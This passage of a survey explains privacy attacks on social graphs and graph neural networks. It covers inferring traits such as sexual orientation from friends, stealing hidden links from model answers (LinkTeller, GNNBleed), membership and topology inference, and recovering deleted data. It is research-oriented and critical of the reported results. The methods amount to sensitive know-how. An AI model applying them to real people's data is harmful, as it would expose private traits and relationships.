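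His lecture slides, *Complex Privacy in Online Social Networks*, describe data on the first 20 million Friendster users, about three million of whom had public information on their profiles. Predictions improved as the network grew and as more members shared their contact lists. Each additional member who shared contacts also harmed outsiders' privacy more on a large network than on a small one. Gizmodo reported that an earlier analysis of Friendster by Garcia and others predicted sexual orientation with 60% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing.

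The predictions could be worse for people who never join, because everyone in the test eventually did, and late joiners may resemble existing members more than people who stay away do. However, Garcia used only basic public information, and a company would have much more.

Garcia, Goel and colleagues ran a similar test on location in *Collective aspects of privacy in the Twitter social network*. They took a random sample of 1,017 Twitter users and the 68,447 accounts those users had exchanged replies with, and predicted where each user lived from the contacts who had joined Twitter earlier. The predictions were far better than a baseline without this information, and the error was smaller for users with more contacts who shared their address books. Twitter does not publish who shares an address book, so the researchers assumed that anyone who had posted from its mobile app had done so.

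Neither study is evidence that companies make such predictions. Garcia says the Friendster result shows only that platforms could build shadow profiles, not that they are doing so, according to Science News' *On social media, privacy is no longer a personal choice*. Facebook has denied keeping such profiles of non-users, though it stores some of their phone numbers and email addresses, according to Techlicious.

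Bagrow, Liu and Mitchell (2019) used the past tweets of users and their contacts to calculate the best accuracy any method could reach in predicting what a user will write next. The contacts' tweets alone offered about 95% of the accuracy possible in principle, and eight or nine contacts were enough to match the user's own history. These are theoretical limits on predicting words. They don't show that any existing program comes close, or that traits such as religion or health are equally predictable.

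### Borrowing another network

All of these methods need some people in the target's own network to disclose the trait, so they fail if the platform removes the sensitive column for everybody before it shares a graph. *Taipan* (Song and Palanisamy, 2026) describes an attack that avoids this problem by learning how links relate to traits on a different graph where the column is still present. The attacker never queries a model, so there is no unusual traffic for the platform to notice.

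In the first stage of the attack, the attacker trains a set of graph neural networks on the labelled graph to predict several sensitive traits at once. Correlated traits share parts of the system, so learning about one helps predict the others, while unrelated traits stay mostly separate. In the second stage, the attacker applies the system to the target graph and keeps the most confident guesses. The attacker then treats those guesses as true and adjusts a few of the system's settings to fit them, and matches nodes with less certain guesses to the typical profile for each trait value.

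The main test on people's friendships used Pokec, a Slovak social network, with about 67,000 users in each of two provinces. The hidden traits were region, gender and age. How well the attack works depends largely on how similar the two graphs are:

| Labelled graph and target graph | Average AUC over the traits |
|---|---|
| Two halves of the same Pokec province | 0.71–0.80 |
| One Pokec province, then the other | 0.64–0.66 |
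| Credit card customers, then bank clients | 0.51–0.54 |

Song and Palanisamy call the attack effective in the last case too, but its scores there are barely better than guessing. The two financial datasets are also poor substitutes for a social network, because their links connect customers with similar accounts or payment habits, who may not know each other.

Inferring traits together has a limited advantage. Within the second Pokec province, Taipan got all three traits right for 50–56% of users, compared with 41–49% when each trait had its own model. When the labelled graph came from the other province, the separate models had a higher average AUC than Taipan in every comparison and usually got all three traits right more often.

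It is also unclear how much the links contribute to this, because the attacker has the rest of each user's profile, more than 250 columns in Pokec, and the researchers did not test a version without links. They did find that users with many links, and users whose neighbours resembled them, were easier to guess.

Their test of a defence also suggests that the profiles reveal sensitive traits. They replaced the target graph with an artificial one made under differential privacy, at epsilon values from 0.1 (very strict) to 10. In the second Pokec province, the average AUC stayed at about 0.74 or 0.75 at every setting. They note that this defence works mainly by removing links and does not remove the traces of sensitive traits from the profiles.

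### Rare traits and wrong guesses

When a trait is rare, even an accurate test can be wrong about most of the people it flags, as with rare links. *Gaydar and the Fallacy of Decontextualized Measurement* (Gelman, Mattson and Simpson, 2018) describes a test that is right about 90% of gay people and 90% of straight people, in a population where 4% are gay. Only 27% of the people it flags are gay. Even a test that caught every gay person would have to be right about roughly 96% of straight people for half of those it flagged to be gay.

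Researchers often test on balanced samples, which hides how often predictions of a rare trait would be wrong in the general population. Gelman and colleagues discuss studies that tried to judge sexual orientation from photographs of faces, about half of which showed gay people. In one study, 24 students were right 60% of the time. If they did equally well on gay and straight faces in a population with 4% gay people, only about 6% of the people they identified as gay would be gay.

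The same arithmetic applies to friend lists. Suppose 2% of the 947 men at MIT who had not declared their sexual orientation were gay, as among the men who had, and the students' program had classified 90% of gay men and 90% of other men correctly. It would have found about 18 gay men and wrongly flagged about 93 others as gay.

But a rare trait can still be inferred if the people who have it are often friends with each other. In the Bayes example, two holders among ten friends left the probability unchanged at 10%. If only 1% of people had the trait and 40% of a holder's friends still shared it, holders would make up 0.6% of a non-holder's friends. Two holders among ten friends would then raise the probability from 1% to 44%.

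An observer can also make fewer mistakes by not guessing in doubtful cases. Gelman and colleagues recommend a third category for people within the margin of error. In the original example, someone who named only people with at least four holders among their ten friends would be right 96% of the time and miss 38% of the holders. A cautious employer might accept those misses, but a hostile one who is willing to harm innocent people has no reason to.

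Wrong guesses also cause harm. If colleagues in a hostile workplace infer from a man's friends that he is gay, he can lose his job even if they are wrong. He cannot correct the guess by editing his profile, because it is based on what his friends have written on theirs. To deny it, he would have to state his orientation, which he had chosen to keep private.

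## Learning hidden links from a trained model's answers

Attribute inference uses a person's links to infer one of their traits. In link stealing, the observer cannot see the links and infers them from the answers of a model that a company trained on them.

*Stealing Links from Graph Neural Networks* (He et al.) defines an attack that tries to determine whether two given nodes are linked in the graph used to train a graph neural network (GNN). The attacker has black-box access to the GNN and possibly some background knowledge.

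Link prediction is an older task with a similar aim, and platforms use it to suggest friends. It estimates whether two people are connected or soon will be from visible evidence, such as shared friends or similar profiles, so it has no basis for pairing two close friends who have nothing visible in common. Link stealing can reveal such a connection from a GNN's answers, because the model uses the actual link between the two friends when it calculates their scores.

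*Learning-based Privacy-Preserving Graph Publishing Against Sensitive Link Inference Attacks* (2025) also separates attacks on open model services from attacks on published graphs, where the observer already has the released network and tries to infer the sensitive links. Training a more private model does not protect a graph that a company has published.

### Comparing two people's answers

A new example with four people and two friendships shows how the answers give links away. Ana is friends with Ben, and Cat is friends with Dan. Each person has a value of 1 if they follow politics and 0 if they don't. The company's model averages each person's value with their friend's and returns the average as that person's score.

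| Person | Hidden friend | Own value | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Ben | 1 | 0.5 |
| Ben | Ana | 0 | 0.5 |
| Cat | Dan | 1 | 1 |
| Dan | Cat | 1 | 1 |

An observer using the original values would pair Ana with Cat or Dan, since all three follow politics. With the scores, the observer would correctly pair her with Ben, because the averaging mixed her value with his.

In He and colleagues' simplest attack, the observer measures the distance between the model's prediction scores for two nodes, and a small distance suggests a link. Of the eight distance measures they tried, correlation worked best. The observer can then use clustering to split the pairs into a near group, predicted to be linked, and a far group, predicted not to be.

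An observer may also have up to three kinds of background knowledge: the nodes' attributes (the data about each node that the model uses), some of the hidden links, and a "shadow dataset", a different graph with its own nodes, links and attributes.

An observer may or may not have the attributes, some of the links, and a shadow dataset. This gives eight combinations, and the researchers designed an attack for each. An observer with the attributes can train a second model that ignores the graph and compare its answers with those of the company's model. In the example, the second model would put Ana and Ben 1 apart, while the company's model puts them 0 apart, probably because of the graph. An observer with some of the links can use them as examples to train an attack program. An observer with a shadow dataset can train a GNN on it, learn what the answers for linked pairs look like, and look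 for the same pattern in the answers of the company's model. This works better if the two graphs are of the same kind.

They tested the attacks on eight datasets, three of them citation networks and five of them chemical. None describes relationships between people. On Citeseer, a citation network, they highlight an AUC of 0.878 for an observer with attributes alone and 0.977 for one with all three kinds of knowledge. That makes background knowledge look more important than it was, as their detailed results for the same network show:

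| Knowledge beyond the model's answers | AUC on Citeseer |
|---|---|
| None | 0.959 |
| A shadow dataset (another citation network) | 0.965 |
| Some of the links | 0.973 |
| Attributes and some of the links | 0.981 |
| All three | 0.977 |

An observer who has the attributes could score higher than 0.878 by ignoring them and comparing only the model's answers. Adding the shadow dataset lowered the score slightly because the researchers had to drop measurements that do not carry over from one graph to another. Almost all the success on Citeseer came from the model's answers. On ENZYMES, a chemical dataset, the answers alone gave an AUC of 0.635, and knowing some of the links raised it to 0.882.

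The researchers also compared their attacks with link prediction, using a program that was given part of the hidden graph. It predicted whether two nodes were linked from the number of neighbours they shared, that number as a fraction of all their neighbours, and the number of links each node had. Most of the attacks did better. On COX2, another chemical dataset, all eight did, and the best was ahead by more than 20%. But the program was a fairly weak baseline, since it ignored the nodes' attributes, which some of the attacks used.

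### Changing one person's data and watching the others

Comparing answers fails when everybody's answers are alike. If Ben also followed politics, all four scores in the example would be 1, and the observer could not tell who was friends with whom.

An observer who can change the data sent to the model has a better method. In the original example, raising Ben's value from 0 to 0.2 moves Ana's score to (1 + 0.2)/2 = 0.6. Cat's and Dan's scores stay at 1, so Ben is friends with Ana but not with Cat or Dan. The method also works if all four follow politics. Lowering Ben's value from 1 to 0.8 moves Ana's score to 0.9 and leaves Cat's and Dan's unchanged.

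*LinkTeller* (Wu, Long and colleagues, 2021) turned this into an attack. Its scenario is an international internet company in which one division holds records of how users interact and another holds data on their behaviour. Privacy rules stop the first division from sharing its graph, so it trains a GNN on the combined data and lets the second division, the attacker, submit users' data and receive predictions.

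The attacker submits a group of users to the model and records their scores. It then multiplies one user's data by a number slightly above 1, submits the whole group again, and measures how much everyone else's scores change. (Multiplying leaves zeros unchanged, but a real profile contains many values.) After doing this for each user, the attacker ranks all pairs by how strongly one user's data affects the other's scores and predicts that the top pairs are linked.

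In a graph convolutional network with one averaging step, two people without a link provably have no influence on each other. With k steps, influence reaches people at most k links away. Most working models average at least twice, so the model's answers for friends of friends change too, and the attacker has to rely on the answers for direct friends generally changing more.

The main test used friendships between users of Twitch, a video streaming site. The researchers trained a model on users in Spain to predict whether a streamer uses explicit language, then applied it to users in other countries. They tested every pair of users in random samples of 500. The attacker must also guess how common links are to decide how many pairs to declare linked.

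| Attacker's guess at the number of links (Russian users) | Precision | Share of links found |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the true number | 95.1% | 26.0% |
| The true number | 71.8% | 78.5% |
| Four times the true number | 22.5% | 98.1% |

Among French users, an attacker who correctly guessed the number of links found 78.2% of them, with a precision of 84.1%. The attack that compares answers found almost none in either country.

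This comparison is a little unfair to the older method, which measured similarity by correlation. When a model chooses between two answers, the correlation between any two people's scores is either 1 or −1, so it shows only whether the model favors the same answer for both. However, the older method also failed on a protein network with many possible labels, so the lack of detail in the Twitch scores doesn't fully explain its failure.

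### Models that accept new people

He and colleagues attacked models that can answer only about nodes in their training graph. The observer names a node, and the model uses all of that node's links to answer. Social networks gain members every day, so a model that can also handle new people is more useful, but this raises the question of who supplies a new person's links.

In LinkTeller, the company supplies the links between the people in a query. *Link Stealing Attacks Against Inductive Graph Neural Networks* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2024) considers services where the customer has to supply them. An observer wants to know whether two people were linked in the training graph, and submits each person only once, either with neighbours up to two steps away or with none. The observer also has a shadow dataset from a similar source.

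A later study compared its attacks with stronger baselines than the 2020 study had, including link prediction programs with access to people's attributes as well as parts of the graph. Combining this information with the model's answers raised the AUC by an average of 6.5% across six datasets, with the largest gain, 12.5%, on the DBLP graph. The attacks also relied less than link prediction on similarity between the two people, which helps an observer find surprising links.

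The attack also works when the observer submits a person with no neighbours, so that the model does no averaging between friends. If Ana's data goes in alone, Ben's value isn't used to compute her score. Their link could have affected the score only by shaping the model's weights during training, along with every other link in the graph. Some of the attack's success here probably comes from homophily, since a GNN is good at sorting people into groups, and people in the same group are often connected. To that extent, the attack is close to link prediction with a better description of each person.

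Song, Kabir and Mehnaz (2023), in *GNNBleed*, assumed an observer who cannot ask about the targets at all and sees scores only for accounts under their own control. To test whether Ana and Ben are friends, the observer needs three accounts:

1. The observer links one account to Ana and two to Ben.
2. The observer records the scores of Ana's new contact and of one of Ben's.
3. The observer changes the profile of Ben's other new contact and checks how far the two recorded scores have moved.

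If Ana and Ben are friends, the change can reach Ana's new contact in three steps, through Ben and then Ana. The unchanged account next to Ben is always two steps from the change, so the shift in the model's answer for that account shows how much weight the model gives to the altered account. The score for the pair is the shift for Ana's new contact divided by the shift for the unchanged account next to Ben. Without this correction, the attack would do worse on models that learn how much weight to give each neighbour.

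The method needs a model that carries information at least three steps, and the researchers attacked models that carry it three and four steps. Wu, He and colleagues note that GNNs of this kind usually carry it at most two. The LinkTeller proof implies that in a graph convolutional network with at most two steps, the account near Ana would not react at all, whether or not she and Ben were friends.

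Song and colleagues tested the attack on seven graphs, including friendships on Twitch and the music site Last.fm. On deeper models, its F1 score was at least 0.8 for every graph, while comparing the model's answers scored about 0.2. The F1 score combines precision with the share of links found and has a maximum of 1.

The test was harder than earlier ones because its unlinked pairs were friends of friends. Two random users are usually so far apart in the graph that one has no influence on the other, and almost any method can tell that they aren't linked. Distinguishing a person's friends from their friends' friends is more difficult and more useful.

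Other users' activity weakens the attack, since their changes move the scores too. On Last.fm, when nobody else changed anything, an observer who knew the scores of a fifth of the target's friends found 65% of the other friends with 99% precision. When the researchers simulated activity by other users, precision fell to 63%, even though the observer used a version of the attack designed for it.

A company might also release embeddings, the lists of numbers that a GNN computes for each node before it makes a prediction. *GraphTheft* (2024) found that links were much easier to infer from embeddings than from prediction scores, with success rates of up to 98% on Cora, the small citation network. *Unlearning Inversion Attacks for Graph Neural Networks* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack designed to recover links that a company has deleted from a trained model without retraining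 it from scratch. The attack uses the model's answers and part of the graph. If it works on a real service, deleting a friendship might not hide that it existed. Other studies have tried to reconstruct whole networks, and a 2026 audit covered GNNs that also use language models.

### What the scores mean in a whole network

He and colleagues tested equal numbers of linked and unlinked pairs, so their results don't show how far false alarms would outnumber real links in a whole network, as in the VK example.

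Suppose a network has 10,000 users and 100,000 links, or 20 per person on average. It has about 50 million possible pairs, and one in 500 is linked. An attack that tested every pair would do as follows:

| Links found | False alarms among unlinked pairs | Correct positives | False positives | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 90,000 | 2.5 million | 3.5% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 90,000 | 50,000 | 64% |
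| 20.3% | 0.1% | 20,300 | 50,000 | 29% |

The last row uses a result from Agbaje and Olufowobi (2026), *Revisiting Asymmetries in Black-box Link Stealing against Graph Neural Networks*. They argue that an average over all pairs is the wrong measure of privacy, because an observer gains most from a few links found with very few false alarms. On Cora, an attack that compared answers by correlation had an AUC of 0.926. At one false alarm per 1,000 unlinked pairs, it found 20.3% of the links. They consider this a serious leak, and it would be for some of the people involved, although about 70% of the pairs the attack named in the network of 10,000 users would be wrong.

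The clustering version of He and colleagues' attack does much worse by this standard. On Citeseer it found 99.1% of the links with a precision of 78.8%, but half of the tested pairs were linked, so it raised false alarms for about 27% of the unlinked pairs. At the same rates, it would raise 13 million false alarms in the larger network, and its precision would be below 1%.

LinkTeller's results are more reliable because the researchers tested every pair among the 500 users, which kept links as rare as they really were in that group. But its precision of 71.8% might not be the same among millions of users, where there are many more unlinked pairs for each link.

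An observer who targets a particular person has better odds of finding real links. Suppose Ana has 50 colleagues and is friends with 10 of them. An attack that finds 90% of links with 5% false alarms would correctly identify nine friends and mistake two other colleagues for friends, a precision of 82%. However, colleagues tend to have friends in common, and Song et al. found such pairs the hardest to separate. If the false alarm rate among colleagues were 40%, the attack would mistake 16 of them for friends and its precision would fall to 36%. Choosing likely pairs therefore raises precision only if the attack can still tell Ana's friends from people who only have friends in common with her.

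### Which links are most exposed

Links between people whom the model puts in different groups are, on average, easier to steal by comparing the model's answers. *Demystifying Uneven Vulnerability of Link Stealing Attacks against Graph Neural Networks* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives a theoretical argument that some groups of links are more exposed than others. It also reports large gaps in tests on nine datasets, including a difference of about 25% in AUC between groups of links in a credit network.

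Agbaje and Olufowobi attribute the gap to how the model distributes its scores. If the model is confident that two people belong to the same group, it gives both a high score for that group and low scores for the others, so their scores are close whether or not they are friends. If it is confident that they belong to different groups, their scores are far apart. A friendship between them tends to make the model less confident about both, which brings their scores closer and makes them stand out from other pairs in different groups.

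On Cora, the AUC was 0.923 for pairs in different groups and 0.746 for pairs in the same group. *VertexSerum* (2023) reports a smaller gap on Citeseer, with an AUC of 0.987 over all pairs and 0.912 within one group.

Friendships across group lines matter for privacy because other people are least likely to guess them. For example, a member of a strict religious community may want to hide a friendship with someone who has left it. Link prediction would probably miss that friendship, but comparing a model's answers might reveal it.

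Links within groups are still not safe. Agbaje and Olufowobi stretched the small remaining differences between the scores of people in the same group, separately for each group. In a network of researchers who have published together, this raised the share of same-group links found by an attack using correlation from 0.8% to 6.4%, at 0.1% false alarms. The correction did not help on PubMed, a citation network, where the share stayed at 0.1%, and on a network of products that customers buy together it lowered the AUC from 0.850 to 0.795. Under the strict limit on false alarms, same-group links can even be easier to find than links between groups. The unmodified attack found 22.9% of Cora's same-group links and 16.4% of the others.

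Attacks that change someone's data can instead exploit the fact that each friend counts for more when a person has few of them. If Ben is Ana's only friend, raising his value by 0.2 moves her score by 0.1. If Ana has nine friends, it moves her score by 0.02, and with 144 friends, the average on VK, by about 0.001.

In the LinkTeller experiments on Russian Twitch users, an attacker who correctly guessed the number of links found 92.6% of them among users with at most five links. The attacker found 65.7% among users with at least ten, though with higher precision. People who connect with only a few others may do so because they value privacy, yet this kind of attack finds the largest share of their links.

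### Who could carry out these attacks

Each attack assumes a different kind of access:

| Attack | What the observer must be able to do |
|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Get prediction scores for both people |
| LinkTeller | Get scores for a whole group, change each person's data and ask again |
| Wu, He and colleagues | Submit data on both people to the model, and obtain a similar graph |
| GNNBleed | Link new accounts to both people, change a profile and see those accounts' scores |

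The observer in GNNBleed comes closest to an ordinary user but needs scores that users rarely see. A LinkedIn member, for example, sees notifications but not the probabilities behind them. On a network with mutual friendships, both targets would also have to accept a stranger's request, an objection Narayanan and Shmatikov raised to the planted accounts in earlier attacks. Many companies also use only a sample of each person's neighbours to save computing time. Song and colleagues found that sampling disables the version of their attack described above if the sample leaves out the observer's accounts, and weakens the version designed for changing networks.

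Attacks by a company's own staff or contractors are easier to imagine. Wu, Long and colleagues based LinkTeller on an arrangement they had seen in industry, though they don't name the company or report any misuse. The security company in He and colleagues' fake-account scenario would also have what the simplest attack needs. The *GraphTheft* results suggest that a LinkedIn team reusing the company's daily member embeddings could learn a good deal about the links used to compute them, although LinkedIn's graph is far larger and more varied than the graphs tested.

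A company can try to make its model's answers reveal less. When He and colleagues limited a model to its two highest scores for each node, the attack's AUC for an observer who knew some of the links fell from 0.973 to 0.958 on Citeseer and from 0.961 to 0.855 on AIDS, a chemical dataset. Wu, He and colleagues found that returning only the predicted label was not an effective defence against their attacks either. Wu, Long and colleagues suggest watching for customers who repeatedly submit the same people with small changes, which would catch their own method but not one that asks about each person once. They and others have also tested adding noise to the graph before training.

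These studies show that a rule against copying a graph from one department to another is not enough to keep the graph private if the second department can query a model trained on it. All of them used public datasets and models that the researchers trained themselves, so they don't measure how often anyone steals links from a working service.

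## Training membership, groups and whole networks

An observer who can query a trained graph neural network (GNN) may learn more from it than single links. Researchers study four other kinds of inference, listed here with an invented example of harm for each:

| Inference | What the observer works out | Example of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | Whether a person's record was in the training data | A lender learns that an applicant's record helped train a model for a gambling clinic |
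| Label inference | The trait or category that the model assigns to a person | An employer learns that a platform has flagged a job applicant for spreading misinformation |
| Property inference | A fact about a group as a whole | A company learns that the staff of one warehouse have become unusually close-knit and suspects they are forming a union |
| Topology inference | The shape of a whole network, link by link | A harasser finds the few people who hold an isolated community together |

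### Was this person in the training data?

Membership inference works because models tend to be more confident about examples from their training data than about new ones. A single score doesn't show whether the model is unusually confident, so the observer needs something to compare it with. Olatunji, Nejdl and Khosla (2021), in *Membership Inference Attack on Graph Neural Networks*, used an imitation model, which papers call a "shadow model". The attack has four steps:

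1. The observer trains a GNN on similar data, so that it behaves like the company's model.
2. The observer knows whose records went into the imitation model, and collects its scores for those people and for others.
3. A second program learns to tell the two sets of scores apart.
4. The observer gives that program the company's scores for the target.

Links between members and non-members complicate the test. In an ordinary table, a person's score depends only on their own record and the model, but a GNN also uses their neighbours' data. If Ana was not in the training data but her friend Ben was, her score may still look like a member's because the model averages in Ben's record. If Ana was in the training data but the observer submits her record without her friends, her score may look like a non-member's because the model was trained on her record combined with theirs. One attack therefore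 queries the model twice for each person, once with their record alone and once with neighbours up to two steps away.

Some GNNs answer only about people in their training graph. With those, getting any answer about Ana already shows that she is in the graph. Lassila, Östman and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Bayes-Optimal Membership Inference Attacks*, therefore studied models that accept new people. They derived the best possible way to weigh the evidence and then a version that is practical to compute. For a person without links, the practical version comes down to one line:

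odds of membership = prior odds × (company model's probability for the true answer) / (imitation models' average probability for it)

Suppose there is a 50% chance that Ana is a member. The company's model gives 0.9 to her true category, and the imitation models give it 0.6 on average. The odds that she is a member are then 0.9 to 0.6, or 1.5 to 1, which is a probability of 60%. If the imitation models gave 0.95 on average, the ratio could not exceed 1/0.95, because the company's model can give at most 1, and the probability could not exceed 51%. The test therefore reveals little about the membership of people who are easy to predict, and more about that of unusual people.

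In a graph, Ana's presence also changes her neighbours' scores, so the formula multiplies in another factor for each neighbour who was in the training data. If adding Ana raises the probability of Ben's true category from 0.70 to 0.77 in the company's model, the factor is 1.1. If she makes no difference to Ben in the imitation models, the odds that she was in the training data rise from 1.5 to 1.65, a probability of 62%. The observer doesn't know which neighbours were members, so the attack repeats the calculation under several guesses and averages the results.

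The researchers compared the attacks using eight imitation models:

| Graph | AUC, older attack | AUC, new attack without neighbours | AUC, new attack with neighbours | Members found with neighbours, at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 8.4% |
| PubMed | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 5.2% |
| Flickr | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 3.0% |
| GitHub | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 2.8% |

The neighbours' scores helped on the three larger graphs, where the older attack was no better than guessing, but made the result worse on Cora. An attack designed for ordinary data reached an AUC of 0.89 on Cora with 128 imitation models, but the researchers regard attacks on that scale as a proof of concept, because training so many models is often infeasible for large datasets.

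These scores are low, given that the observer had the full graph from which the company drew its training data, including everyone's true category. Half of the tested people were members, so at the Flickr rates, about 75% of the people the attack labeled as members would be members. If only one person in ten were a member, that would drop to 25%. On this evidence, an outsider would learn little about most people in a large training graph.

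### Labels, and models that read text

A label is the category that a model learns to predict. He, Wen and colleagues tested two ways of inferring a target's label. The first assigns the target the most common label among its neighbours in the graph. In the second, the observer creates a new account, links it to the target and reads the model's scores for the new account. If that account has an empty profile and no other links, the model has almost no data except the target's, so its scores are largely a prediction of the target's label. This method doesn't require knowing anybody's label, but the target may have to accept the link.

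Those two attacks were part of a 2026 audit of GNNs that use language models to process text such as profiles, posts or abstracts. The audit covered ten datasets and 42 combinations of six text-processing methods with seven GNN designs, plus three more recent language models. The researchers used six attacks, two each for links, labels and membership. For comparison, they also trained GNNs on simpler text features, such as word counts.

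Language models made the GNNs more accurate. The best combination with a standard GNN design raised accuracy from 65.6% to 83.1% on product categories, but only from 63.7% to 67.7% on Instagram users and from 60.0% to 62.8% on Reddit users. These GNNs also leaked more than those with simpler features. Label and membership attacks were consistently more successful against them, and link attacks generally were too. The choice of language model made little difference to the link attacks.

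The researchers looked for the cause in a network of 13,167 recent papers. With a language model, linked papers were closer together in the GNN's internal representation and unlinked papers were further apart. The gap in confidence between training papers and other papers was also wider.

The link result may partly reflect similarity between the papers' texts rather than leakage from the GNN. A good language model can recognize papers on the same subject, which often cite each other, so an observer who has the abstracts could use one to find many of the linked pairs without querying the GNN. This objection doesn't apply to membership, because a paper's text doesn't show whether it was in the training data.

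### Facts about a group

An embedding can summarise a single node or a whole network. The simplest way to embed a network is to average the values the GNN has computed for its nodes. For the four listeners in the first example, one round of averaging gave Ana 2, Ben 2, Chloe 1.5 and Dev 0, so the network's value is 1.375. This is close to the group's true average of 1.5 but doesn't reveal anyone's own listening hours.

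A real embedding contains many numbers and can also reflect how many links a network has or how densely its nodes cluster. An observer can infer such a property by collecting other networks where it is known, computing their embeddings and training a model to predict the property from the embedding.

An observer can also use the embedding to build a new graph. *Safeguarding Graph Neural Networks against Topology Inference Attacks* (Fu, Hong and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier attack of this kind, which appears to be the one in *Inference Attacks Against Graph Neural Networks* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2022). The new graph has similar statistics to the original, such as how the number of links varies between nodes and how often a node's neighbours are linked to each other, but it doesn't show who is linked to whom. A company worried about a union could learn from it that a warehouse's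 staff are close-knit, but not which workers to dismiss. The attack requires the embedding, which an ordinary customer of a prediction service doesn't receive.

### Rebuilding the whole network

Fu and colleagues' own attacks try to recover the actual links using only the model's output scores and the number of links in the target graph. That number lets them extend attacks on single links to the whole graph. The observer rates every pair of people, ranks the pairs, and keeps as many of the top pairs as there are links. Two of the attacks rate a pair by how similar the model's outputs are for the two people. The third uses influence, meaning how much a change around one person alters the model's output for the other.

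The measure of success is the overlap between the real and inferred graphs, which is the number of links they share divided by the number that appear in either. The four listeners have the links Ana–Ben, Ana–Chloe, Ben–Chloe and Chloe–Dev. If an attack keeps four pairs but picks Ana–Dev instead of Chloe–Dev, three of its links are right. The two graphs contain five different links, so the overlap is 3/5, or 60%, even though 75% of the inferred links are real.

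The influence attack recovered everything in the main tests:

| Graph | Comparing answers, samples of 100 nodes | Comparing answers, whole graph | Influence, both tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora (2,708 papers) | 28% | 11% | 100% |
| Citeseer (3,327 papers) | 17% | 11% | 100% |
| Emory (social network, 5,125 members) | 18% | 7% | 100% |

On Cora, the influence attack also recovered the communities and the 100 best-connected papers perfectly (a score of 1), while the attacks that compared answers scored between 0.13 and 0.19 on those tasks. The figures in the table are for a graph convolutional network. Against GraphSAGE, another common design, the influence attack's overlap on the samples was 83% for Cora and 95% for Emory.

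A score of 100% requires very favourable conditions. The observer knew every node's attributes, could send unlimited queries and had the exact number of links. Nobody publishes the number of friendships among 100 particular people, although Fu and colleagues point out that data firms such as Statista publish link counts for major social networks. An observer who assumed twice the true number of links would get an overlap of only 50%, even with a perfect ranking. The observer must also be able to change the links that the model uses, as well as read its scores, because the influence measure works by altering a person's neighbourhood.

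The number of pairs is another obstacle. Emory has about 13 million possible pairs, and VK has more than a billion times as many. Fu and colleagues suggest dividing a large graph into parts, attacking each one and merging the results. This would miss links between parts unless the observer also tested those pairs.

An observer who has a copy of the model can instead guess a graph and correct it. In *Beyond Homophily*, Zhou, Han and colleagues (2026) run a candidate graph through the model, compare the results at each stage with whatever real values the observer has, and adjust the candidate until the two match.

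In the example with two hidden friendships, Ana, Cat and Dan follow politics and Ben doesn't, and the model gives Ana and Ben a score of 0.5 and Cat and Dan a score of 1. If the observer knows that everyone has exactly one friend, there are three ways to pair them up, and only Ana–Ben with Cat–Dan produces those scores. Without that knowledge, the observer can't rule out a graph with only the Ana–Ben link. Cat and Dan score 1 whether or not they are friends, so that graph matches every score but misses their friendship.

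Zhou and colleagues also studied which values reveal the most about links. Averaging several kinds of evidence often added little and sometimes made guesses about links worse. In networks where linked nodes tend to differ, labels were unreliable evidence of links, and the internal values of a model designed for such networks could reveal more than its final scores. Results from citation networks, where linked papers are usually alike, may therefore not apply to a dating site, where many links join a man and a woman.

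Explanations of automated decisions can also expose links. *ReconXF* (Sahoo, Joshi and Mishra, 2025) describes a hypothetical social network that must publish which parts of a user's profile led to a moderation decision, but adds random noise to protect the profiles and labels themselves. Because a GNN's decision about one user depends partly on that user's contacts, the explanation can contain information about them. The paper's attack filters out some of the noise and combines the result with the explanations to rebuild the graph. It did better than an earlier attack designed for data without noise.

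### Recovering what people have deleted

People may ask a company to delete a friendship or their whole record. Retraining a large model without the deleted data takes a lot of computation, so researchers have developed "unlearning" methods, which adjust the trained model to remove the data's influence.

Deleting data can reveal what a person wanted to hide. Suppose Ana and Ben end their friendship and the company removes the link. Ana's score goes from 0.5 to 1 and Ben's from 0.5 to 0, while Cat's and Dan's stay the same. Anyone who kept the old scores can see that only Ana's and Ben's changed and infer that they were friends. This works even if the company removes every trace of the link, because the inference relies on the change in scores. The inference becomes harder when one update includes thousands of deletions.

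*GraphToxin* (Song and Palanisamy, 2025) presents an attack that compares versions of a model from before and after a person's data is deleted. The attacker could be a hosting company that archived the old model, perhaps for backup, or a customer who saved the old model's answers. The attack searches for the data whose removal would best explain the difference between the two versions. It tries to recover the deleted person's profile and links, as well as the profiles of their neighbours, who may not have asked for any deletion.

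The customer's version of the attack still requires some knowledge, such as how many people and links the company removed. To test a worst case, the researchers deleted the 10% of nodes with the most links, reasoning that attackers prefer prominent targets. They report that existing defences were largely ineffective. They also warn against checking a deletion with membership inference alone, because that test could detect almost no leak even when their attack rebuilt the deleted data.

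Zhang, Wang and colleagues recover deleted links without the model from before the deletion. They found that after unlearning, a model's predictions tend to be less confident for the people at either end of a deleted link than for others. Their attack compares the model's confidence for each person with its confidence for their neighbours, then sets how similar the model's outputs for two people must be to suggest a link. It needs part of both people's friend lists and a similar graph to train on. Its AUC for deleted links was between 0.83 and 0.96 across four graphs and three unlearning methods. On LastFM, the only social network among the four, its AUC was 0.90–0.91, against 0.83–0.85 for an older link-stealing attack.

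A high score need not mean that the model retains traces of the link. D'Angelo, Gullo and colleagues (2026), in *Lethe*, compared 15 deletion methods with the ideal solution, a model retrained from scratch without the deleted links. On a citation network of 169,000 papers, an attack that compared answers had an AUC of 0.833 for the deleted links against both the original model and the retrained one, which had never used those links. The attack was probably detecting similarity between the papers. Zhang, Wang and colleagues mainly compared their attack with other attacks and with link prediction, not with a retrained model, so it is unclear how much of their success came from traces of the deleted links.

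D'Angelo and colleagues also found that deleted links are easier to detect in sparse parts of the graph, where data has few other paths to travel along. They used LinkTeller, the attack that changes one person's data and measures the effect on others' scores. For links in sparse areas, its AUC was about 0.75–0.85 after every deletion method on four of the five graphs. For links in busy areas, it was between 0.38 and 0.64. Someone with few connections who deletes one of them is therefore more exposed than someone with hundreds.

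Some deletion methods come with a mathematical guarantee that the adjusted model is close to a retrained one. In these tests, they did not consistently make the attacks less successful, and one of them cut accuracy on the Flickr graph to 5.3%. Even if the adjusted model matched the retrained one exactly, an observer could still guess any link that can be guessed from the retrained model.

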